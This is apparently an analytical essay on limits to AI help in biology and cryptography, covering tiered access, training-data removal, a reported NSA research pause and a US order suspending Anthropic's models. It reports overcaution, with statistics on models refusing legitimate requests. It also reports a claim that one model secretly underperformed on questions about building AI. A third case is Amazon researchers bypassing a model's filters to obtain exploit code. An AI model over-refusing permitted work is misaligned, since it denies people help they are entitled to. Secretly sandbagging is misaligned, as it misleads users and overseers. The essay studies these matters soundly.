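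*Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refused a question on biosecurity grounds, while the older Claude Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered it. Quick, who wrote the question and graded the answers, gave 85 per cent to the best answers from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and 75 per cent to the one from Opus 5. DeepSeek's best answer cost five cents and took under four minutes, while Opus 5's cost $2.15. A single question graded by the person who wrote it can't show which model is best at biology, but the results do show that a scientist could quickly get a good answer from another model.

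The refusal therefore hindered Constantinides and Quick very little. Open-weight models make over-refusal less harmful by giving researchers an alternative, but an attacker can switch models just as quickly. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of BioTIER's 398 risky questions, and even the strictest open-weight model refused fewer than half. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts open-weight models only about four months behind closed ones in ability, and says that strict safeguards "offer little practical security" if capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available.

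That conclusion goes somewhat too far. BioTIER counts any substantive answer, right or wrong. Quick could spot the errors in the models' reports, but a novice with bad intentions could not, and wrong advice held back many of the novices in the Active Site trial. Open-weight models are therefore a better substitute for a closed model when the user is an expert than when the user is a beginner. A four-month delay may also be worthwhile if it gives people time to prepare a defence.

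A company could use the same gap to decide when to relax a refusal. It could regularly put the questions it refuses to the best open-weight models and ask experts to grade the answers. If an open-weight model reliably answers a question near the boundary, that would be a good reason to stop refusing it. The company should be slower to relax refusals to give working instructions for a weapon, because its own model may still be more accurate, and because always copying the most permissive model maker would let that maker set the standard for everyone.

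### Four kinds of limit

People who want to reduce the cost of refusals have proposed several ways to do it, and open-weight models affect each of them differently.

| Limit | Who it stops | Who it wrongly stops | What open-weight models do to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower refusals | People who ask a company's system for the most dangerous help | Scientists whose work falls just inside the boundary | Users can switch to a model that answers, or remove a model's training to refuse |
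| Tiered access | People who can't show who they are and why they need the help | Honest scientists without a recognised institution | Anyone who fails the check can switch, honest or not |
| Removing material from training | Anyone who relies on what the model has learned | Every scientist who needs the material, however trustworthy | It still works after download, until someone supplies the material |
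| Controls on biological data | People who want to train specialised models on the data | Researchers who can't get approval | It limits makers of open and closed models alike, but can't recall data that people have already copied |

### Narrower refusals

Companies have already narrowed some refusals. When a filter in Claude Fable 5 detected a biology question, it often passed the question to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update in August cut these transfers by about 85 per cent in the company's own tests. That figure doesn't show whether more dangerous questions now get through. BioTIER measured responses to both risky and harmless questions when Google changed the safeguards on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Between May and July 2026, the model's refusals of risky questions rose from 46 to 74 per cent, while its answers to harmless ones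 hardly changed.

Models could also refuse more narrowly by considering why someone is asking. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested whether they do this with rules rather than science, using 1,290 invented requests for help breaking a rule. In most cases the rule was unjust or absurd, came from someone with no right to impose it, or allowed a justified exception. One example is a housing policy that discriminates by family status. The models refused 75 per cent of these requests, and 60 per cent even when helping required no dangerous knowledge. In more than half of the refusals, the model discussed why the rule might not deserve obedience.

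That last share is probably too high, because the AI system that classified the responses found such discussion more often than human reviewers did. Still, the result suggests that a model can recognise a good reason to help and still refuse. The most permissive model, Grok 4, was not much better at telling bad rules from fair ones. It helped with 58 per cent of the requests to break bad rules, but also with a third of the requests to break fair ones.

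In dangerous research, it can be sensible for an AI to ignore a user's stated reason, because a vaccine scientist and an attacker can type the same explanation. That explanation should count for more if the company can check it.

### Tiered access

*Tiered access*, which companies often call trusted access, gives vetted users help that a company denies to the public. Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anyone can use Fable, which has safeguards that block or limit risky work in biology and computer security. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that only vetted organisations can use Mythos, and that life scientists apply through a verification programme. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos conversations for 30 days to look for misuse.

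Comparing the two versions gives a rough estimate of how much the public safeguards reduce performance. On a test of AI agents doing scientific research, Mythos scored 75.3 per cent and Fable 74.6, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The average loss is tiny, but it could be large for the few people who work on viruses. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, Fable models still blocked professional questions about biology and drug development in late August, which left those researchers with the Opus models. Opus 5.5 scored 58.7 per cent on the same test, so using it instead of Fable 5.2 would be a much larger loss.

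OpenAI matches the amount of vetting to the risk. Its *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two levels of access to a family of models for biologists. The Discovery level covers everyday work such as reading papers and analysing data. The Research level covers more advanced biology and requires a further review. OpenAI has a separate scheme for its ordinary models. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires an organisation that wants to join to prove its identity, describe its research and name someone to watch for misuse by its own staff. The organisation must also report any suspected misuse within 24 hours.

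Vetting doesn't have to be perfect to be worthwhile. In the earlier example where a company should refuse, helping everyone would save 300 lives a year but add 1,000 expected deaths. If vetting let in 80 per cent of the honest users and 10 per cent of the attackers, and harm and benefit fell in proportion, helping the approved users would save 240 lives and add 100 expected deaths, which is better than refusing everyone. With these numbers, vetting is worthwhile whenever an honest applicant is more than about 3.3 times as likely as an attacker to get through.

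Marshall and colleagues warn that users may share their passwords, and that it's harder to verify someone's intentions than their identity. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. Such a scientist would probably have passed any check of credentials. A government weapons programme could also apply through a real institute with real publications. Tiered access is therefore better at stopping novices than professionals. The records it creates may help investigators, but only after an attack.

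### Leaving material out of training

Marshall and colleagues would go further with BioTIER's highest-risk set and remove such material from the text that models learn from. A model can't reveal what it never learned, even if someone gets past the filter or strips out the model's training to refuse. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea on fairly small models by removing text related to biological threats. The models knew much less about the subject, did about as well as before on others, and resisted long attempts to teach them the missing material. But they could still use that material when it appeared in the user's question.

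Removal probably works better for biology than for computer security. Many important facts in biology come from experiments and are hard to deduce, whereas a strong programmer can work out many computer attacks from general knowledge of software.

The drawback of removing material from training data is that it affects all users alike. A company can switch off a filter for a vetted scientist, but to provide knowledge the model never acquired, it would have to train another model or supply the documents. Removal therefore suits the small amount of material that almost no honest person needs. Marshall and colleagues recommend it only for the highest-risk set and would reserve the dual-use material for verified scientists.

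### Controls on biological data

Some biological AI models learn from genetic sequences and laboratory measurements instead of ordinary text. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black et al., 2026) proposes that governments and research funders restrict access to a narrow set of pathogen data that AI could make especially dangerous. Almost all other biological data would stay open, and governments would regularly review and refine the restrictions.

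This is the only one of the four limits that could bind every developer at once, since nobody can train a model on data they can't get. It works best for data that scientists have not yet collected or released. But it depends on the people who guard the data, and they can fail badly, as the misuse of American children's genetic records showed.

The main danger is delay, since developers of coronavirus vaccines were able to start early because data was published openly. The bird-flu dispute also showed that nobody can share data selectively without a system for choosing who gets it. Governments that adopt the proposal should therefore set up the approval system first, and make sure that public health laboratories anywhere can get data from a new outbreak without waiting for approval.

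### Scientists without the right institution

OpenAI concedes in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". Its remedies are mainly for organisations, which leaves out many individuals. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a self-described virologist in Taiwan says the system refused to answer whether acidity changes inside virus-infected cells, and that their university had no institutional account through which to apply. An American doctoral student in immunology reports being unable to apply with a personal account. Nobody has verified these stories, but they fit the published rules. OpenAI's special plan for academic laboratories covers only universities in the United States.

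In August, Anthropic offered 10,000 free or cheap subscriptions to scientists around the world, but only the head of a laboratory at an academic or non-profit institution can apply. Students need a supervisor to apply, and independent scientists can't qualify, even though the human right to science also belongs to people outside institutions. Rules like these can do the most harm where they are hardest to meet. Many dangerous diseases are common in poorer countries, so local scientists have good reasons to study them and may have no expert colleague to ask when an AI system refuses.

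Defenders of tiered access reply that companies can open their vetting to more applicants, and OpenAI has begun to do so. GPT-Rosalind was at first available only to business customers in the United States, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) says that eligible organisations anywhere have been able to apply since September. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* also invites academics to propose defensive projects.

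Widening access is riskier if it makes the check easier to cheat. In the example above, suppose a looser check let in 95 per cent of honest users but also 30 per cent of attackers. The help would then save 285 lives but add 300 expected deaths, so the company would do better to refuse everyone. The company therefore needs to let individuals in on evidence that is hard to fake. The doctoral student on the forum suggested a yearly check of identity, criminal record, qualifications and publications, but admitted that criminal records would be harder to check abroad. A national academy, a research funder or a university's biosafety board could vouch for people whose employers have no contract with an AI company.

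Mill preferred a register of poison sales to requiring a doctor's certificate, which suggests how much an AI company should ask of researchers. Requiring every applicant to belong to an approved organisation resembles the certificate, because some honest people can never meet that rule. For most dual-use biology, the company could instead verify each person's identity and record what they asked, which would resemble Mill's register and be open to far more people. For help that could contribute to a pandemic, a register is too weak, and the company should also require independent approval of the project.

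Narrower refusals would help people without an institution even more. The virologist in Taiwan should not need permission to ask about the acidity of a cell, nor should Quick need it to ask about soap. When a company stops restricting an ordinary question, every student and independent scientist can immediately ask it without applying for access.

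## Should AI be used to look for weaknesses in encryption?

Other scientists already knew the answer to the question about soap, but in encryption, AI systems are finding weaknesses that nobody has published. Anyone who learns of one can use it to repair the affected systems or to read other people's messages.

Most internet encryption relies on either RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography. RSA depends on the difficulty of factoring, and elliptic-curve cryptography depends on a different problem that is also easy to set and apparently very hard to solve. Nobody has proved that either problem is hard, and AI Frontiers calls such unproven assumptions shaky. People trust them mainly because mathematicians have failed for decades to find a fast solution. A large quantum computer could solve both problems, so cryptographers have developed *post-quantum cryptography*, which runs on ordinary computers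 but relies on problems that should be hard even for a quantum computer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first post-quantum standards in 2024, and most of them rely on lattice problems.

### The lattice papers

A lattice is a regular grid of points, which Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, illustrates with graph paper before extending it to three dimensions and then to hundreds or thousands. Finding the grid point nearest to a stray mark is easy on paper, but nobody knows a fast way to do it in hundreds of dimensions. Lattice encryption relies on problems of this kind to protect messages. To save time, the standards use *structured* lattices, whose points follow an extra algebraic pattern. The best practical attacks ignore this pattern, according to Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography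 results*.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a way for a quantum computer to exploit the pattern. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the company used unreleased Claude models in the research. A structured lattice is made of blocks of size $n$. For a fixed number of blocks, the attack's running time grows roughly as $n^{\log n}$, whereas cryptographers had expected something closer to $2^n$. With constants omitted and logarithms in base 2, doubling $n$ from 256 to 512 multiplies the first quantity by about 131,000 and the second by a 78-digit number.

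The constants are so large that the attack is useless in practice. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of the current standards would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations. For comparison, the observable universe contains about $2^{266}$ atoms. The growth rate also doesn't apply directly to the standards, because they gain strength by adding blocks, not by making each block larger. Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage already use one of these standards, ML-KEM. Ryan advises its users to do nothing for now, because people who change their encryption in a hurry make mistakes.

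CIRG expects better versions of the attack soon, but nobody knows whether they will threaten real systems. It recommends continuing the switch to post-quantum methods, since a much smaller quantum computer would be enough to break the older ones. It also wants more standards that rely on different kinds of mathematics. Ben-Sasson agrees and recommends methods based on hash functions, which turn data into a short digital fingerprint. He runs StarkWare, a company whose technology uses them.

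Anthropic gave its results to several of the outside cryptographers two weeks before publishing them. It also reported negative results, including that it found no faster attack by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems and no faster quantum attack on unstructured lattices. CIRG regards this as meaningful evidence that the unstructured systems are secure. It asks AI companies to say which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each, since a failed attack is reassuring only if the attempt was serious.

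### A warning without details

Two days later the NSA (2026), the US agency that breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own secrets, said that AI companies had told it about other discoveries, which affect some cryptography now in use. It urged the operators of classified and military systems to move to post-quantum cryptography faster. In a joint statement quoted in *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA and two other federal offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, called on all organisations to switch to post-quantum cryptography as soon as possible.

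Neither the government nor the companies named the affected methods. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had been at a briefing, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk. This was a precaution and doesn't show that anyone had broken either method. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that the experts who could have explained the danger were staying quiet, and that panic is an expensive way to upgrade computer systems. *NIST mulls more 'aggressive' timeline on PQC migration* (Johnson, 2026) reports that NIST stood by its post-quantum standards and began considering whether to retire older methods sooner.

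On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had found the weaknesses separately. They said the weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. The two sets of findings are easy to confuse. Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the new systems, while both companies withheld attacks on some of the systems now in use.

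The companies also withheld the exact dates of the discoveries and restricted access to the findings. The stronger safeguards they promised cover both the models they sell and those they use themselves. They had expected to take several years to move their own systems to post-quantum methods, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

### What unnamed sources say about a pause

Two days before Anthropic and OpenAI released their joint statement, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this kind of research. The companies did not mention a pause in their statement, and described testing their models' cryptographic abilities as ongoing work.

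Most of what is known about the request comes from unnamed sources. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an article for the news site Axios, VandeHei (2026) says that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making much faster progress than expected. They had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government then asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei does not give a source for this information and writes that it is unclear whether all the companies complied.

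Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) carries a Reuters report in which two unnamed people said that all three companies had paused. One of these people said Anthropic had been waiting since October. If so, Anthropic published the lattice papers during its own pause. That is possible if it had finished the work earlier, or if the pause covered only attacks on older systems.

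The same two people said the NSA was considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies and let the agency see important findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies conduct such work and who sees the results. His remarks are consistent with a pause but do not confirm one.

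On 8 December, the NSA told Axios that it "is not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports," according to *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026). It said it was working with the companies to protect them from foreign spies. In the passages Lotz quotes, the agency neither confirms nor denies that it asked for a pause in cryptography research. The request is therefore well reported but not officially confirmed, and outsiders can't tell how much work has stopped.

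### Earlier attempts to control cryptography

The NSA had a similar dispute with universities in the 1970s, after researchers at Stanford and MIT invented public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate secretly without first agreeing on a key. In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that publishing cryptography papers might break arms-export law. Meyer wrote as a private citizen, and the agency said he had acted on his own. At a conference that October, Martin Hellman of Stanford presented his students' work himself, because the university's lawyers thought they could defend a professor more easily than a student. MIT stopped sending out copies of the RSA paper for a few months. In 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised that using the export rules to stop scientists from publishing their own ideas about cryptography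 would be unconstitutional.

In April 1978 the US government put a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. Davida had invented a device for encrypting data, and under the order he could have gone to prison for describing it. His university protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within about two months.

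Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, then argued openly for legal control over cryptography research and suggested the government's powers over atomic research as a possible model. Congress never gave him that control. In 1981 a group of academics and officials instead recommended a voluntary scheme in which authors would send papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency could request changes but not require them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Many cryptographers ignored the scheme, the agency seldom asked for changes, and it gradually fell out of use. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography. The programmer John Gilmore obtained a copy and posted it online. In the 1990s the government also tried to control exports of strong encryption, and largely failed.

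These disputes were mostly about ways to make codes. If the controls had worked, the public might have waited longer for the encryption that protects online banking. The findings that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld are ways to break codes, so keeping them secret doesn't deprive anyone of protection in the same way. The reported request also went to only three companies, whereas Inman needed the cooperation of academics at many universities.

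Two other cases are better evidence of how long mathematical secrets last. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British code-breaking agency GCHQ, discovered essentially the same method as RSA. The agency kept it secret, and researchers at MIT found it independently four years later. In 1974 an IBM team found a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called *differential cryptanalysis*, and kept it secret after talking to the NSA. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the same idea in 1990.

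IBM's secret therefore lasted about sixteen years, and the company used it to strengthen the cipher it was designing, which became an American standard. Secrecy kept attackers from learning the method of attack, but it also kept other designers from protecting their systems against it. FEAL, a Japanese cipher published in 1987, turned out to be very vulnerable. Only people were searching while both secrets lasted, and AI will probably make rediscovery faster.

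### Delaying disclosure and slowing discovery

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues that researchers who find a threat to working systems should disclose it carefully, and may need to wait while others assess the danger and prepare repairs (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). But she opposes slowing the research itself, because cryptography has become strong through open attempts to break it, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies.

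Goldwasser has a commercial interest because she co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells software for computing on data while it remains encrypted. Such products usually rely on structured lattices, so she has a reason to play down the lattice papers, though CIRG also found no practical threat. Her defence of further research is less obviously self-serving, because a better attack on lattices could ruin her company's products.

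Her distinction assumes that a laboratory can keep a discovery secret, and the strongest reply is that it may not be able to. Once a company has found an attack, spies can steal the method from its files or get it from its employees. Lotz quotes the NSA's warning that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting their models, research, and people". A thief could use the method at once, while defenders would need years to replace the old systems. On this view, finding weaknesses faster than anyone can repair them mainly helps whoever steals the results.

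The strength of this reply depends on how soon a rival would find the weakness anyway and how much the discovery speeds up the repairs. Suppose replacing the old encryption would take eight years without a specific warning. The table shows how many years the old systems would remain in use after a rival learned to break them.

| Assumptions | Nobody searches | A company finds the weakness and keeps the method secret | A rival steals the method at once |
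|---|---|---|---|
| Rival would find it in 4 years; discovery cuts replacement to 3 years | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Rival would find it in 4 years; discovery cuts replacement to 6 years | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Rival would find it in 10 years; discovery cuts replacement to 6 years | 0 | 0 | 6 |

In the first row, searching is better even if theft is certain. In the second, it is better only if the chance of theft is below 50 per cent. In the third, searching can only do harm, because defenders would have finished before the rival found anything.

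The events of 2026 suggest that the rival is less than ten years away. Geo News cites estimates that China's AI models are only about 90 days behind American ones, and one of its unnamed sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months. A rival 90 days behind in general ability wouldn't necessarily find the same weakness 90 days later, since it also has to look in the right place. But rivals now know from the American announcement that there is something to find. Soghoian therefore thinks a pause is bound to fail, telling Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

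The discovery has also speeded up some repairs. Google and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, have brought their plans forward, as have the two AI companies. Other organisations will be slower. In 2004 researchers published a practical weakness in MD5, a method for checking that data is genuine. Eight years later investigators found that Flame, a spying program, had used a weakness of the same kind to pass itself off as Microsoft software. The NSA warns that some devices have cryptography built into their hardware and may need expensive replacements.

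Neither side separates research on old systems from research on their replacements, but the argument is different for each. Companies already know that they need to replace the old systems. Finding another attack on those systems would give companies more reason to hurry and might show which systems to replace first, but thieves could steal the attack. Finding a weakness in a post-quantum standard would be much more useful to defenders now, before the whole world depends on that standard. Briefly pausing the search for stronger attacks on old systems is therefore defensible, provided companies use the time to secure their findings. If the pause also covers the new standards, it delays the tests those standards most need.

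### How encryption differs from a pathogen

A mathematician who finds a weakness in encryption discovers a threat that already existed, and that a foreign intelligence agency may already be using. Deciding not to look would leave that threat in place, whereas deciding not to make a virus more dangerous prevents a new one. Defenders are also better prepared for a weakness in encryption than for a new virus, because a replacement for the old encryption already exists.

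Trying to break an encryption system is also the main way to find out whether it is safe. In July 2022, NIST chose an encryption method called SIKE for further study as a possible standard. Later that month, the researchers Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke one version in about an hour on an ordinary computer. Hardly anyone was using SIKE yet, so they did very little harm and may have prevented a great deal. Creating a dangerous virus to find out whether it would spread has no comparable benefit, because nobody was planning to put that virus into everyday use.

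The comparison with biology has two limits. If an AI system found a practical attack on the lattice standards, defenders might have no finished replacement for some uses, which is one reason CIRG wants more alternatives. And controls like those on synthetic DNA could not stop someone from using a stolen mathematical method.

### Messages that someone has already copied

Replacing encryption protects new messages but not ones an adversary has already copied. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information, hoping to read it later. If a spy copied a hospital's encrypted records in 2026 and the hospital switched to perfect encryption in 2027, the spy could still read the copies after learning how to break the old method.

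The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a test for this danger. Let $x$ be the number of years that data must stay secret, $y$ the number of years before its owner replaces the encryption, and $z$ the number of years before an adversary can break it. Some of the data is at risk if $x + y > z$. Suppose medical records must stay private for 20 years, the hospital needs three years to switch, and an adversary will be able to break the encryption in ten. Since 20 + 3 is greater than 10, some records are at risk. Switching in one year would protect the records sent during the other two, but an adversary who copied records today could still read them in ten years, when they should stay private for another ten.

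Researchers usually publish a flaw once a repair is ready, but a repair can't protect encrypted messages that someone has already copied. So a company has a reason to keep its code-breaking method secret even after everyone has switched to a new system. That reason weakens as the old messages become less important. It is also weaker for digital signatures, which prove that a message or software update comes from the right source. A forged signature is useful only while somebody still accepts the old kind, so replacing the system solves most of the problem.

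Long secrecy could repeat the mistake made with FEAL, whose designers did not know about an attack that others had already found. Anthropic and OpenAI could reduce this risk by showing their attack methods to a few independent cryptographers, who could check whether the same idea threatens other systems. They could also name the affected encryption methods before publishing the attacks. That would give rivals a hint, but organisations would know what to replace first, and many others would be spared needless panic.

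### What should an AI system help with?

The two companies promised safeguards against new attacks on widely used cryptography. If the safeguards stay that narrow, students could still ask an AI system how known attacks work, and programmers could still use it to find mistakes in their own encryption software. AI systems should also help people attack proposed cryptographic systems that nobody relies on yet, as Castryck and Decru did, because a flaw does the least harm at that stage.

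Cryptographers usually begin by attacking a deliberately weakened version of a real system, then try to extend the attack to the full one, so an AI system can't always distinguish a harmless exercise from one that is turning into a serious attack. A filter that blocked every such exercise would repeat the over-refusal seen in biology and leave the testing of public standards to the few companies and agencies with unrestricted models. Tiered access would suit this work better. An AI company could give vetted cryptographers fuller help if they agreed to report any practical attack privately before publishing it.

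Security clearances would be a poor way to choose those cryptographers, because the US government rarely grants them to foreigners. A source quoted by Geo News said some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it. The designers of ML-KEM worked mostly in Europe, and the two researchers who broke SIKE were in Belgium. A clearance rule could therefore exclude many of the people best able to test the encryption that Americans are hurrying to adopt.

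## Who should decide which questions AI may help with?

If officials used security clearances to decide which cryptographers could use unrestricted models, they would also be deciding who gets AI's help with a branch of mathematics. AI companies currently make most decisions of this kind. Scientists, governments and the public also have a claim to decide, and each has already ruled on some dangerous research or on the AI systems that might assist it.

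### Scientists judging their own field

Scientists usually understand the dangers of their field better than anyone else. A legislator might restrict any research with "virus" in its name and overlook a dull-sounding technique that matters more. Scientists can also revise rules when they learn more, as biologists did after recombinant DNA turned out to be safer than they had feared.

In 1775, the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would stop examining perpetual-motion machines. Inventors had been bringing it these machines for decades, and the ones that seemed to work usually had hidden mechanisms. Critics called the announcement an act of tyranny, but the decision was defensible because an inventor could still have changed the academy's mind by building a machine that plainly worked, and anyone outside the academy could go on trying.

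Mistakes in dangerous biology can hurt people who had no part in deciding whether to do the research. At Asilomar in 1975, biologists agreed on ways to contain altered bacteria but set aside wider ethical questions, including whether people should ever alter human genes. The public had no vote, and Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed the research moratorium and lifted it.

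Kennedy had a point. A microbiologist may know better than anyone how likely a germ is to escape from a laboratory, but has no special knowledge of how much risk the neighbours should have to bear. The biologists also wanted to do the experiments, which gave them a reason to think the risk acceptable. Their caution shows that scientists don't always follow their self-interest, but the neighbours still had no say in the decision.

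The fifteen experts who wrote BioTIER's questions could judge from their expertise which answers would help someone obtain a dangerous pathogen, but not how many honest virologists an AI company may turn away to stop one attacker.

### Companies choosing what they sell

AI companies know their own systems, see what people ask and can change a filter quickly. They also have a claim to decide because a company may choose what it sells, as a bookshop chooses its stock.

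El Touny (2026), in *Silenced by Design*, argues that AI refusals are becoming a form of private censorship. El Touny asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarise a magazine article and a think-tank report about the Israeli army's use of AI in Gaza. Copilot declined because of "blocked content", without explaining who had blocked it or why. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all gave summaries. El Touny compares such refusals to earlier censorship by churches and states, and thinks companies refuse mainly to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity. Companies can also change their charters and priorities, so El Touny considers it unwise to let them police themselves.

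One refusal and a short online survey can't show how common political refusals are. Both documents were already public, and summarising them would not have helped anyone build a weapon. El Touny accepts that a system should refuse people with malicious aims and that companies have legitimate interests. The complaint is therefore strong against vague refusals on political subjects and much weaker against refusals to give weapons instructions.

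Three of the systems did answer, which also supports the companies' reply, because a dissatisfied customer could switch to one of them. But El Touny points out that some people can use only the system their employer or country allows. For them, one company's choice of what to sell determines what they can ask.

El Touny recommends that companies involve users in shaping refusals, get parents' consent for children's use, adapt the wording to the person, offer optional identity checks for research, give partial answers where they can, and briefly explain any complete refusal. Explaining refusals would take the least effort and would address much of the complaint. A company could name the rule it applied without revealing exactly which words set off the filter, because those details would help people get round it.

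Anthropic gave such an explanation for a decision it made in June 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company deliberately set the model's filters to block many computer-security requests that were probably harmless. A looser filter would have missed more of the dangerous ones, and the company wanted to make the model's other abilities widely available. When a filter blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user, and a weaker model answers instead.

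That is a reasonable policy, but the company that chose it earned money from the release, while honest programmers put up with the refusals. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Fable 5 also gave deliberately worse answers about how to build powerful AI models. If that is right, the company hid this limit from users. Hidden limits damage users' autonomy more than open refusals do.

### The order of 12 June

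An elected government has a better claim than a company to make rules for everybody. It can bind every company equally, it may know from its spies which countries are building weapons, and voters can remove it. Some AI companies agree. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wanted governments to have the power to block a model that outside assessors found too dangerous. He also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Within days, the US government blocked two of Anthropic's models.

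Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anyone could use Fable 5, while Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, was for selected partners who defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way round Fable 5's filters. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with White House officials, according to a PBS NewsHour segment by Sy and Hudgins.

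At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to stop every foreign national from using either model, including those living in the United States and its own employees. The company had less than ninety minutes to comply, Gizmodo reports. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complains that the letter contained no details of the danger.

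The two sides disagreed about how serious Amazon's discovery was. In Rozenshtein's account, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the method gave people a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to repair the model or withdraw it. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and already known. It later reported that every model it tried, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same attack code. If so, blocking Fable 5 did little to hinder attackers, who could use another model. This evidence came from the company with the most to lose, but the government published no evidence to counter it.

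Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter of protest organised by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) explains that security teams often write code like the example in Amazon's report to understand and repair flaws. The signatories feared that companies would remove abilities that defenders rely on. According to Defense One (2026), they asked the government to consult industry and universities, make its rules democratically, enforce them openly and give companies time to correct faults.

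The legal basis for the order was doubtful. Commerce can privately tell a company that it needs a licence to export something, without first consulting the public, and has used this power to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein thought it plausible that the law covered AI models in some way, but called the letter "standardless". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. A Fable 5 user sends a question and gets an answer but never receives the model, so it is hard to say what Anthropic has exported. Also, the rule Commerce cited concerned military intelligence in a few countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, whereas the order applied to foreigners from every country. One company sued on 23 June, arguing that access to a model is not an export.

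On 26 June Commerce let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the rest of the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99 per cent of the time but also interrupted ordinary programming more often. It had also promised government testers earlier access to its future models. After the 26 June decision, Tech Policy Press observed that the government had done little to explain why it had used export controls.

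The order lasted eighteen days and was much broader than the concern behind it. Officials were worried about computer security, but people translating letters or studying malaria also lost access to the model. Officials could have given Anthropic a few days to block the method, or restricted only work on software flaws. A faster and broader order than either of these would have been justified if Fable 5 had been giving users instructions for causing a pandemic, but nobody alleged that.

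An earlier quarrel makes the government's motives harder to judge. In February the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the government use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, welcomed the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right. This doesn't show that the order was a punishment. Officials could have answered that suspicion by showing that they applied published criteria to every company, but they had no such criteria. Just Security noted at the time that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons. The public could read the letter only after Bloomberg obtained it.

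### Reviewing models before their release

The government was already designing a gentler procedure. On 2 June President Trump had ordered officials to create a voluntary scheme under which companies would submit powerful models for up to 30 days of review before release. His order specifically ruled out compulsory licensing, but the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, argues that the letter of 12 June imposed it.

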